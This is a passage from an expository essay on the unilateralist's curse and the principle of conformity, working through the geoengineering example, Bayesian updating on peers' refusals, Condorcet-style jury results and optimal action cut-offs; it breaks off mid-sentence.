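# Acting alone when many peers have declined: the principle of conformity

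## The situation and the principle

The principle of conformity is a proposed rule for people who could each, acting alone, do something that affects everyone. Under this rule, roughly, each person should be slower to act on her own judgement than if nobody else could act. The rule belongs partly to epistemology, where philosophers ask how far other people's opinions should change one's own, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the facts are uncertain. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrated the problem behind the rule with a case about the climate in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

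Suppose geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the earth's environment, has advanced so far that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Each nation considers doing so separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

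The twentieth nation need not be selfish or careless, and it may even be right. But one favourable judgement out of twenty is enough to start the programme, so the most optimistic nation decides for all of them, and its estimate is the one most likely to be too high. If the aerosols would do harm, each additional nation able to release them raises the chance that one will misjudge the matter badly enough to go ahead. When each agent acts on her own estimate alone, such actions happen too often, a tendency Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the goods, and so overpays.

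### The terms of the case

A unilateralist situation is one in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome for all, whatever the other members want. The twenty nations are in one because each can act without the others' help and none can stop another. The problem is milder when people can undo the action, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing mistakes still wastes resources, that the damage may set in before anyone notices it, and that supporters and opponents may waste effort repeatedly reversing each other's actions.

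The argument assumes that every agent acts for the common good and that the action's value does not depend on who takes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, deliberately defines the common good loosely. It includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and may also include how wellbeing is distributed and things whose value does not depend on anyone's wellbeing. The assumption that all agents act for the common good affects how much the twentieth nation can learn from the other nineteen decisions. If all twenty governments want the same thing, they disagree only about whether cooling the planet would achieve it. If a government declines because its own farmers would lose rain, the others learn little about whether the world would benefit.

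A refusal is a decision not to act, made by someone who could; restraint is the same decision made by a group. Refusals can be hard to recognise because action offers fewer options than belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates this with a doctor whose colleagues agree that surgery and continued medication are about equally good for a patient. She can suspend judgement on which is better, but the patient goes without surgery while she hesitates. Similarly, a government that is undecided about releasing aerosols releases none, and from outside its indecision looks like a refusal.

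Peers are people who are about equally well informed and reliable on the question. One may have more evidence and the other more time or less bias, as long as these differences cancel out. Exact equality is rare, but that may not matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but someone who has to act on their weights and cannot tell who is heavier has no reason to act differently than if they weighed the same.

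Whether two people count as equally reliable can depend on whether the comparison takes their disagreement into account. I might think an acquaintance just as likely as I am to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, and yet be 95% sure that she would be wrong if she denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with two students who know from their record in mathematics that, when their answers differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the remaining 20%. The students are equals even given that they disagree. The nineteen refusals weigh most heavily on a government that thinks the others are its equals in this second sense.

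Judgements are independent when one government's mistake does not make another's more likely. The judgements of twenty governments are nearly independent if each commissions its own studies, but not if all of them rely on a single climate model, because an error in that model may make them all wrong.

The reverse of acting alone is spoiling, in which one agent blocks an outcome that needs everyone's participation. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in existence weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays. Bostrom and colleagues see the same structure in treaties that every signatory must ratify and in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but governments often defend them by appeal to the common good. In 2011,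 for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) describes the symmetry between the two cases, in which the most optimistic agent decides when anyone can act and the most pessimistic decides when everyone must agree.

It is unclear how often clean examples occur in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and even strengthened the climate example by noting that most cities could afford the aerosols. But he thought it very unlikely that one city would start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world, because states settle such matters through slow negotiations, in which they also exchange information and estimates. In other cases, institutions catch errors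 later. He argued that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because a long series of later tests exists to find those side effects. Strictly, she is not in a unilateralist situation, because her decision does not put the drug on the market. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where no such safeguards exist, as with rare catastrophes, badly regulated industries and new technologies. That seems right, and it means the principle is needed in fewer cases.

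### The principle and its origin

The principle applies to an agent in a unilateralist situation who is acting out of concern for the common good. It is to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level that one would expect, in advance, to lift the curse. Bostrom and colleagues define a policy as lifting the curse if, were all agents in unilateralist situations to follow it, one would expect neither too many nor too few initiatives as a result of the curse.

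As defined, the principle does not ban acting alone. If all twenty governments resolved never to move without the others, a cooling programme that would benefit the world might never start, and the group would have gone from too many initiatives to too few. The principle is also a rule for everyone in the situation, assessed before the results are known, so a single lone action cannot refute it by turning out well or prove it by ending in disaster.

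The idea circulated for some years before it reached a journal. Armstrong's 2012 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was an addendum to a paper by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, which he listed as still in preparation. The Oxford Martin School dates their working paper to 1 January 2013. The journal *Social Epistemology* received the article in November 2014, accepted it in June 2015 and published it online on 26 January 2016. The principle has the same wording in both versions, but the article discusses objections more briefly. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues separately discussed the worry that better coordination might strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break up by leaving. The article mainly kept the historical objection that much progress seems to have come from people who defied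 their contemporaries.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and the action threshold

A numerical example shows how the principle applies to a particular agent. Suppose the leader of the twentieth nation thinks, on her own evidence and before taking account of anyone else, that there is a 90% probability that releasing the aerosols would be good for the world. The world gains 1 unit of value if the release is good and loses 4 if it is bad. If nobody acts, nothing changes.

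Should she act on a probability *p*? Acting brings an expected *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4, which comes to 5*p* − 4. That is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Her action threshold, the probability of the action being good above which she is willing to take it, is therefore 80%. In general, for a gain *G* and a loss *L*,

threshold = *L* / (*G* + *L*) = 1 / (1 + *G*/*L*).

Medicine has had the same formula for about half a century, as a rule for when to treat a patient who may be ill, though it is not widely used outside teaching. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm of wrongly holding back divided by the harm of wrongly acting. In the leader's case *r* is 1/4. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* has the same expression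 in terms of the benefits and harms of treatment.

The stakes are often hard to quantify, so Nixon and colleagues use the formula in reverse, starting from the probability and asking how unequal the stakes would have to be. A patient with a 20% chance of needing treatment should receive it only if wrongly withholding it is at least four times as bad as wrongly giving it. The leader, whose estimate is 90%, can ask whether a failed release would be more than nine times as bad as a successful one would be good. If so, she should hold back even on her own estimate.

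The formula doesn't include other people's opinions, so the threshold is 80% whether the other nineteen governments agree with her, disagree or have never considered the question. If a disputed release would provoke retaliation, the threshold rises because retaliation makes the loss from acting larger than 4, not because the others disagree. But their opinions can change the probability that she compares with the threshold, and that change is easiest to follow using odds.

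The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the threshold of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the action is good divided by its probability if the action is bad. Suppose another government judges such questions correctly two times in three, whether the action is good or bad, and acts on its judgement. It will refuse a good action one time in three and a bad one two times in three, so its refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The refusal should lower the leader's odds from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, which is still just high enough for her to act. A second refusal, independent of the first, lowers them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and she should not act. This lower figure is her overall belief, which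 takes account of the others' judgements. Her own evidence and her threshold have not changed.

### Three claims in one word

"Conformity" is a loose name for the principle, because it runs together three separate claims:

- Refusals are evidence. When informed people who could act decide not to, that should lower one's confidence that the action is good.
- An agent who could act alone should demand more of her own estimate before she does, even if she has heard from nobody.
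- An agent should yield in action to the group, or to some agreed procedure, whatever she believes.

The claim that refusals are evidence is about belief, and the leader's drop from 90% to 69% is an example. It applies only to refusals she knows about, and their weight depends on who refused and whether they judged independently. If the refusals bring her overall belief below 80%, ordinary prudence may be reason enough not to release the aerosols. If her overall belief stays above 80%, this claim gives her no reason to hold back.

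Requiring the leader to have a stronger estimate of her own before anyone has spoken looks odder, since silence seems to carry no information. The forum essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains the reasoning. If some other government is going to release aerosols anyway, the leader's choice makes no difference, so she can set that possibility aside. Her choice matters only in the decisive case, where nobody else acts. If the other governments follow their own estimates, all nineteen have judged against the release in that case. She should therefore ask how likely the action is to be good *given* that nineteen others would decline, and compare that probability with her 80% threshold. To pass, her own estimate will have to be well above 80%. (The other leaders can reason in the same way, which complicates matters greatly.) Once she has heard all nineteen refusals and lowered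 her estimate to account for them, she should not lower it again for being in the decisive case, because that would count the same refusals twice.

A different kind of claim is that the leader should yield in action, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She may remain at 90% and say so publicly, and still not release the aerosols, because a law, a vote or some other shared rule assigns the decision elsewhere. The case for complying rests on what happens when everyone in her position follows such a rule, so studies of the atmosphere cannot settle whether she ought to comply. The drawback is that she will sometimes have to forgo an action that she has good reason to think beneficial.

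One can accept any of the three claims without the others. A philosopher who thinks a person may keep her opinion when her peers disagree can still hold that she should obey a vote. Someone else may lower her confidence as much as the refusals warrant, remain above her threshold for acting, and deny that she owes the group anything more. An objection to one claim, or evidence for it, therefore may not bear on the others.

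None of the three is the social pressure to fit in that "conformity" usually suggests. Someone who gives in to social pressure is responding to the disapproval that dissent would bring, but the reasons behind the principle do not depend on disapproval. A government that could release aerosols untraceably would feel no pressure to fit in, but would have the same reasons to hesitate. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues treat herd mentality and excessive deference to authority as separate biases, which may already hold people back from acting alone. They warn that where such biases are still strong, removing the curse could make things worse, because the curse may have been offsetting them.

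## How far known refusals should lower one's confidence

Two refusals were enough to bring the confidence of the twentieth nation's leader below her threshold, and in the climate case nineteen governments declined. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the reliability of juries, developed the original formula for weighing a whole group of verdicts. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived a more general version.

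### From verdicts to odds

Suppose the odds that the action is good start at 1 to 1. Each person who could act judges it separately and is right with probability *p*, which is above one half and is the same whether the action is good or bad. Those who judge the action good favour it, and the rest decline.

A favourable verdict is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as probable if the action is good as if it is bad. For a refusal the ratio is the other way up. A dissenter who favours the action therefore multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*) for her own verdict and divides them by the same number for each of the *k* peers who declined, which leaves

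odds that the action is good = (*p*/(1 − *p*))¹⁻ᵏ.

A single refusal exactly cancels her own verdict. If she and her only peer disagree, her confidence that the action is good returns to 50%, whether both of them are right 60% or 99% of the time. Each further refusal lowers it. When *p* is 0.6, each one cuts the odds by a third, so her confidence is 40% after two refusals, about 16.5% after five, about 2.5% after ten and about 0.07% after nineteen.

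In this formula, only the difference between the number of verdicts for and against matters, an odd feature that List makes the centre of his article. Neither the size of the group nor the proportion in favour affects the answer. One government in favour and nineteen against should lower confidence exactly as much as 491 in favour and 509 against, since the margin is eighteen in both cases. A dissenter should therefore count supporters as carefully as refusals. If a climate scientist favours the release but has no aerosols to release, her verdict still cancels one government's refusal, provided she is as reliable as a government and reached her verdict independently.

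Condorcet's formula holds only when the odds start even, while List allows any starting odds. If only a quarter of proposals of this kind do good, the odds start at 1 to 3, and a dissenter who is right 60% of the time can be only 33% confident in a proposal she judges good, before anybody has refused. A person's estimate already combines the starting odds with her own evidence, so the leader who is 90% confident can start with odds of 9 to 1 and multiply them by 2/3 for each refusal from a government that is right 60% of the time. Her confidence falls to exactly her 80% threshold after two refusals, to 73% after three, and to 0.4% after nineteen.

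Nineteen refusals can reduce a confident estimate to almost nothing, even if each government is right only 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on the nineteen having decided independently, and I doubt that many real groups of governments come close to that.

### A dissenter with better evidence

A dissenter may reply that she knows more than her peers. Suppose her evidence makes her right 95% of the time, while they are still right 60% of the time. Her verdict now multiplies the starting odds by 19, and each refusal multiplies them by 2/3. Starting from even odds, the table shows the probability that the action is good for her and for a dissenter who is no more accurate than her peers.

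| Known refusals | Dissenter right 60% of the time | Dissenter right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 93% |
| 2 | 40% | 89% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 71% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 43% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 19 | 0.07% | 0.9% |

After seven refusals, the better-informed dissenter's confidence is 53%, and the eighth lowers it below 50%. If she needs to be 80% confident to act, four refusals stop her by lowering her confidence to 79%.

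Greater accuracy helps less than one might expect. If she were right 99% of the time, and so made a fifth as many mistakes, it would take twelve refusals, instead of eight, to outweigh her judgement. To keep her confidence above one half against nineteen refusals, she would have to be wrong less than once in 2,200 judgements of this kind. Hardly anyone has a long enough record to show this, and there is also a dispute over when a person may count herself more reliable than her peers at all.

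The comparison also depends on the peers having declined without her evidence. If she can show it to them, she should, because she will learn more from their answers than from any calculation of what they would have thought. If they have already seen it and still decline, it no longer gives her an advantage over them.

### Peers who decline almost everything

So far a peer's refusal has been as reliable as her approval. Real peers may decline for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the action, such as cost, inertia or fear of blame, and then they will decline most good actions as well as most bad ones. The calculation can allow for this. If peers decline a good action with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*, each refusal has the likelihood ratio *a*/*b*, and

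new odds = old odds × (*a*/*b*)ᵏ.

If peers decline good actions 95% of the time and bad ones 99% of the time, each refusal multiplies the odds that an action is good by about 0.96. Twenty refusals then lower the confidence of a dissenter who starts at 50% only to about 30%. If peers instead decline good actions 40% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, the same twenty refusals lower it to about 0.03%. In both cases twenty people have declined and nobody has acted, but the remaining odds are more than a thousand times higher in the first.

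The dissenter most needs to know how often these peers would have declined a good proposal, and their record may help show this. If the same governments turned down nearly every past proposal that others later carried out successfully, their refusals deserve little weight, however many there are. This holds even if they also usually turn down bad proposals.

Approval from such cautious peers is much stronger evidence than refusal. They approve 5% of good actions and 1% of bad ones, so one approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by five and outweighs 38 refusals. If the dissenter is as hard to persuade as they are, her own approval raises the probability that the action is good from 50% to 83%, and twenty refusals lower it only to 69%. That is below an 80% threshold, but the action is still more likely good than bad, even though twenty of the twenty-one people who considered it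 declined.

List proved a related result for judges who do better than chance on both good and bad cases. If they recognise bad cases more reliably than good ones, the margin alone no longer determines the answer, and the same margin is more favourable to the proposal in a larger group. An approval then counts for more than a refusal, so each added pair of opposing verdicts no longer cancels out.

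### A refusal means "below my threshold"

A careful peer acting for the common good can decline a good action even if she doesn't fear blame. She will decline whenever she thinks the probability that the action is good is below her threshold for acting. If her threshold is 80% and she thinks the probability is 70%, she declines, even though she thinks the action is more likely good than bad. Her refusal shows only that her probability is below 80%.

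*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) studies how people should respond to each other's probabilities, and one of its examples can be used to calculate how much a peer's refusal should lower one's confidence. In the example, the chance that a peer holds a given probability *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. A peer who refuses whenever her probability is below 80% will then refuse with probability 0.8², or 64%, if the action is good, and with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%, if it is bad. The likelihood ratio of her refusal is 64/96, or 2/3, the same as for a peer who gives a plain verdict and is right 60% of the time.

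For a threshold *t* the same steps give a ratio of *t*/(2 − *t*). If a peer who would act on anything above 50% declines, the odds fall to a third of what they were. At a threshold of 95% the ratio is 0.90. At 98% it is 0.96, about the same as for the peers who decline 95% of good actions and 99% of bad ones. High standards alone can therefore make refusals nearly worthless as evidence, and a dissenter who knows that her peers require near certainty should lose little confidence when they decline.

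The leader would learn far more from a peer's actual probability, *q*, than from a bare refusal. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying one's own odds by the peer's odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). They offer this as a convenient approximation to a full calculation, suited to peers who have separate evidence and respond to it equally well. Suppose the leader is at 90%, or 9 to 1, and one government with a threshold of 80% has declined. If she knows only that, she should multiply her odds by 2/3, which lowers them to 6 to 1, or 86%. If she also learns that the government put the probability at 70%, she should multiply by 7/3 instead, which raises her odds to 21 to 1, or 95%. If the government's figure was 10%, she falls to even odds.

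Easwaran and colleagues argue that a less confident peer can make her more confident. This may seem strange, because averaging the two probabilities would give 80%, and an average can never be above the higher of the two. They support it with a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and a colleague, working it out separately, is 96% sure of the same one. The doctor now has good reason to be more confident, because it is very unlikely that both made a mistake and arrived at the same dosage. Easwaran and colleagues' rule raises her confidence to 99.8%.

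Even a rough answer helps when a peer can't or won't give an exact figure. The leader could ask the government that declined whether it thinks the release is more likely good than bad. On the same assumptions, 39% of peers facing a good action would decline and answer yes, compared with 21% of those facing a bad one, so a yes multiplies her odds by about 1.86. A no multiplies them by 1/3. Her confidence that the release is good therefore ends up at 94% after a yes, which is above her threshold, or at 75% after a no, which is below it.

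Multiplying by the peer's odds assumes that a peer with no evidence either way would report 50%, which is wrong if both people started with shared background knowledge. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California planning a Saturday at the beach, who all know that four days in five are sunny. If one of them then reports 80% confidence in sun, her report adds no new evidence. The solution is to divide the peer's odds by her starting odds before multiplying.

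Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain why this works. Suppose two people each toss the same coin twenty times, and one sees five heads while the other sees fifteen. Both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If they average their opinions, the result has two peaks, although twenty heads in forty tosses suggests a fair coin. Multiplying their opinions gives exactly what each would believe after seeing all forty tosses. If one of them began with a different opinion, dividing her current opinion by her starting one isolates the effect of her evidence.

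The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how confident the refusing government was at first. If its confidence has risen from 40% to 70%, the evidence behind that rise multiplies the leader's odds by 3.5. If both governments began at 90% on the same published studies, and the refusing government has since fallen to 70% on its own new evidence, that evidence counts against the release. A leader who has learnt nothing further herself should then adopt the 70% and hold back.

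The match with the pooled evidence is exact only under certain conditions. Pettigrew and Weisberg require each hypothesis to fix the chances of what each person observes, as a coin's bias does, so that the two people's observations are independent given the hypothesis. They point out that if the two people reported only how likely the next toss was to land heads, multiplying would give the wrong answer and something close to an average would be right. "Releasing the aerosols would be good" covers many ways the climate could respond, so it fits those conditions only loosely. I trust the direction of these adjustments more than their exact size.

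### What the calculation assumes

Condorcet's theorem about majorities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a choice between two options by people who are competent and judge independently. Someone who counts refusals needs those conditions and several more:

- The action is either good or bad, and it does not matter how good or how bad.
- The dissenter knows the starting odds, or has an own estimate that already includes them.
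- She knows how often her peers would decline a good action and how often a bad one.
- The peers' errors are independent, since copied refusals count for fewer than their number.
- Each peer knew that she could act, considered the question and judged it by the common good.
- The dissenter has heard a fair sample of opinion. If supporters keep quiet while opponents publish their reasons, she will count too many refusals.
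- She has not already lowered her own estimate to allow for the refusals.

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could carry out the full Bayesian reasoning in practice, partly because human judgement only approximates it and partly because people can seldom put a number on the value of a real action. Multiplying by a ratio for each refusal is easy, but the ratio is hard to find, and using a best guess does not fully account for how uncertainty about it changes the result.

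Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop the assumption that the judges' accuracy is known, and treat the votes as evidence about it. They find that the probability that the majority is right then depends on the size of the group as well as the margin. Suppose it is equally likely that everyone involved, the dissenter included, is right 60% of the time or is no better than a coin. With one verdict in favour and ten against, the probability that the action is good is about 16%, compared with 2.5% if everyone were known to be right 60% of the time. With 101 in favour and 110 against, the margin is still nine, but the probability is about 48%, because so even a split suggests that the judges are guessing. A dissenter who faces near-unanimous refusal has less reason to think her peers are guessing, because their agreement is itself a sign that they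 can tell good from bad, unless they agree for some other reason.

Treating the action as simply good or bad can also make refusals look less serious than they are. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Each agent gets the sign right 60% of the time if the magnitude of the true value is about a quarter of a typical error, and 84% of the time if it equals a typical error. An accuracy of 60% therefore reflects both the difficulty of the case and the skill of the judge.

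Suppose a dissenter initially thinks four values equally likely: a large benefit, a small benefit, a small harm and a large harm, where "large" means the size of a typical error and "small" means a quarter of that. Leaving her own evidence aside, ten independent refusals raise the probability of the large harm to about 97%. They also raise the probability of benefit she should require before acting, because they change how large a gain or loss she should expect. At first she expects a benefit to be as large as a harm, so this threshold is 50%. After ten refusals, any benefit would almost certainly be small while the likely harm is large, so the threshold rises to about 80%.

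## Acting before the others are heard

A dissenter often knows only that other people could act, not whether they have considered it and declined. She may be unable to find out who they are. Asking them can also be self-defeating when the action is to release information, because a scientist who asks other experts whether to publish a dangerous finding has already revealed it to them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a dissenter in this position should still be more cautious than if nobody else could act. Their reason is statistical and does not depend on what the others have decided.

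### The most optimistic of many estimates

In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the action, *V*, plus a random error. *V* is negative for a harmful action. Suppose each of *N* agents acts if her estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is biased.

Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is below *x*. When *V* is negative, an agent rightly holds back as long as her error is too small to lift her estimate above zero, which means below −*V*. One agent therefore holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), and all *N* do so with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This gives

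probability that at least one agent wrongly acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, an action worth −1 does harm about as large as a typical error, and an action worth −2 does twice as much.

| Agents able to act | Someone takes an action worth −1 | Someone takes an action worth −2 | Nobody takes an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
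| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | almost never |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability of at least one agent taking the action worth −1 passes 50% at four agents, but it is 49.9% with four and passes 50% with five. With twenty agents, the number of nations in the climate case, at least one is more likely than not to take any given action worth more than about −1.8.

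The last column shows why the errors do not cancel out. One agent alone is as likely to miss an action worth +1 as to take one worth −1. In a group, a single overestimate is enough to cause a harmful action, but a good action is missed only if every agent underestimates it. Adding agents therefore makes missed good actions rarer and harmful actions more common, and the chance of a harmful action approaches certainty as the group grows. The only exception Bostrom and colleagues found is when the size of errors is limited. If no agent can overestimate by more than 1, no one will take an action worth −2, however large the group.

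Individual caution slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose every agent underestimates the value of actions by 1 on average. Each agent then takes an action worth −1 only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of eight such agents takes it is still slightly higher than the chance that a single unbiased agent does. A government that knows its peers are cautious therefore cannot conclude that the group as a whole is cautious.

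### Auctions and juries

Economists studied this pattern in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse, before anyone applied it to acting alone. Suppose twenty companies bid for an oilfield that is worth the same to all of them, and their geologists' estimates of its value have independent errors with a standard deviation of $1 million. The average estimate will be close to the true value, but the highest will exceed the true value by about $1.9 million on average. If each company bids its own estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins. With five companies, the expected overestimate is about $1.2 million.

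Bidders can protect themselves by bid shading, which means bidding less than their own estimate. A company that wins probably had the most optimistic geologists, so before bidding, each company works out what the field would be worth if its own bid won, and bids no more than that. A company that also wants a profit must bid even less. The correction grows with the number of rivals, and a company can make it without learning any rival's estimate.

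The two curses involve the same statistical mistake but harm different people. An overoptimistic bidder loses her own money, which gives her a reason to learn from experience in auctions. When a government overestimates the value of releasing aerosols, everyone is harmed, and a government acting for the common good must take all of that harm into account.

A group can use the same information much better by voting, as a jury does. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more likely than any one member to choose the better of two options if the members judge independently and each is right more often than not. If each is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90% and a majority of fifteen 98%. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem, because the average estimate becomes more accurate as a group grows, while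 the highest estimate moves further from the truth. If the true value is −1, the average of five estimates is above zero only 1.3% of the time, but the highest is above zero 58% of the time.

The theorem assumes that people vote for whatever their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this need not be rational for everyone, even when all the voters want the same thing. A vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so a rational voter should decide how to vote by assuming that they are. Suppose fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time vote on an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the other fourteen split seven to seven, their votes cancel, and a voter with favourable evidence should be 75% confident that the action is good. If acting requires only 50% confidence, she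 should vote as her evidence suggests. If it requires 80%, she should vote against the action whatever her evidence, and if everyone reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. The group can avoid this by requiring nine votes to act, since nine favourable verdicts against six would give odds of 27 to 1 that the action is good.

### Choosing as if in the decisive case

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an agent who could act alone should judge the action as if nobody else will act, which is the case where her choice is decisive. A bidder does the same when she values an oilfield as if she had won the auction. How much caution this requires of the agent depends on what she assumes about the others.

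Their worked example assumes that the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of all possible actions are good and most are worth between −1 and 1. The errors in agents' estimates have the same standard deviation. Because an estimate is no more informative than what the agent knew beforehand, an agent who estimates a value of 1 should expect the true value to be about 0.5.

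Each agent then follows a common rule and acts only if her estimate exceeds some cut-off *T*. The group acts if anyone's estimate is above *T*, so the best cut-off is the one that maximises

expected value = average over *V* of *V* × (1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)ᴺ).

The best cut-off for one agent is zero. Bostrom and colleagues found that it rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, and continuing the calculation to twenty gives about 1.84. An agent alone should act if her own evidence makes the action more likely good than bad. If one other agent can act, she needs to be 65% confident that the action is good. With three others she needs to be 76% confident, and with nineteen others about 90%, even though a unit of harm counts no more than a unit of benefit.

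When four agents use a cut-off of 1 instead of 0, the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. They also miss more good actions. The chance that at least one takes an action worth +1 falls from almost 100% to about 94%, and for an action worth +0.5 it falls from 99% to 77%.

These cut-offs assume that every agent knows how the true values and the errors are distributed, how many others could act, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same cut-off. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have different starting assumptions, share some of their information and may not know how many agents there are. An agent could allow for all this, but the calculation would become far more complicated. The direction of the correction seems much more reliable than the figure 1.84.

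### The highest estimate and the only willing agent

In their formula, Bostrom and colleagues describe the decisive agent as the one with the highest estimate, but in their explanation they add that she is the only one who thinks the action is worth taking. These descriptions are not equivalent, because an agent can have the highest estimate in a group where everyone thinks the action is worth taking.

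If one of four agents in the model above has an estimate of 1, the expected value of the action is 0.5 on her evidence alone. It falls to about zero if she learns that the other three estimates are all lower than hers, and to about −0.4 if she learns that they are all below zero, which makes her the only one in favour. If she expects the others to act on any positive estimate, she should use the −0.4 figure, because her choice changes the outcome only when the other three estimates are all below zero.

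The two conditions are equivalent at the best cut-off. If all four agents use a cut-off of 1 and her estimate is exactly 1, then having the highest estimate and being the only agent willing to act both mean that the other three estimates are below 1. The expected value of acting is then zero, which is why 1 is the right cut-off. An agent should act if her estimate is above it and refrain if it is below. Her best choice therefore depends on the rule the others follow, and she has to correct more when they are naive than when they are already careful.

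An agent also learns little from having the highest estimate unless she considers how high it is. Somebody always has the highest estimate, whether the action is good or bad, and with independent errors each agent is equally likely to be that person. The formula printed in Bostrom and colleagues' working paper averages over every estimate the agent might have had, so it leaves her probabilities unchanged. To learn anything, she has to keep her actual estimate fixed and ask how likely it is that all the others' estimates were lower. The cut-offs are unaffected because they come from the separate maximisation above.

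### How much caution recovers

An imaginary group that always knows an action's true value, and so takes every good action and no bad one, provides a benchmark for the gain from careful reasoning. On average over the distribution of true values in the worked example, five agents who each act whenever their own estimate is positive obtain 53% of that group's benefit. One such agent without the other four would obtain 71%. The extra agents therefore make the outcome worse, even though they are all well informed and well meaning.

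If the five adopt the best cut-off, they get 83% without communicating. A majority vote would give them 88%, and acting on the average of their estimates would give them 91%. Bostrom and colleagues concluded from their charts that agents who set a suitable cut-off do nearly as well as agents who can communicate, and these figures support that claim.

With twenty agents, the gap between naive and careful behaviour is much wider. Agents who act on any positive estimate obtain only 23% of the possible benefit, while those who use the best cut-off obtain 89%, a larger share than a group of five careful agents obtains. Adding agents is dangerous only if they ignore one another. If they all act only on strong evidence, a larger group is more likely to include someone who has it.

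### Fifteen agents with one signal each

Game theorists reached the decisive-case argument by studying juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that can convict only if every juror agrees, so one vote to acquit is enough to acquit the defendant. A unilateralist situation has the same structure. Acting alone corresponds to voting to acquit, and leaving a good action undone corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

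In their model, applied to acting alone, fifteen agents consider an action that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time whether the action is good or bad. The agents want the same outcome, cannot communicate and decide at the same time, and each has an action threshold of 50%. An agent who considered only her own favourable signal would be 75% confident that the action is good, and would act.

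Suppose all fifteen agents plan to act on a favourable signal and hold back on an unfavourable one. The choice of an agent with a favourable signal is decisive only if the other fourteen hold back, which under this plan means that their signals are all unfavourable. Her own signal multiplies the odds that the action is good by 3 and each of theirs divides them by 3, which leaves odds of about 1 to 1.6 million. She should therefore hold back. Every agent with a favourable signal would reason the same way, so none of them would keep to the plan.

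The plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one agent could do better by changing only her own strategy. The curse as Bostrom and colleagues first describe it therefore applies to agents who follow their own evidence without considering when their choice will affect the outcome.

It is tempting to conclude that they should all stay silent. But if everyone stays silent whatever her signal, the silence of the other fourteen reveals nothing about their evidence. An agent with a favourable signal is then back at 75%, which is above her threshold, and she should act. Silence by all is not an equilibrium here either. (It would be one if the threshold were 80%, because then no single signal could justify acting.)

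The way out is for agents with favourable signals to act only some of the time. Let *x* be the probability that such an agent acts, and suppose that agents with unfavourable signals never do. If the action is good, a given agent stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75*x*. If it is bad, she stays silent with probability 1 − 0.25*x*. Her silence is thus mild evidence against the action, with a likelihood ratio of

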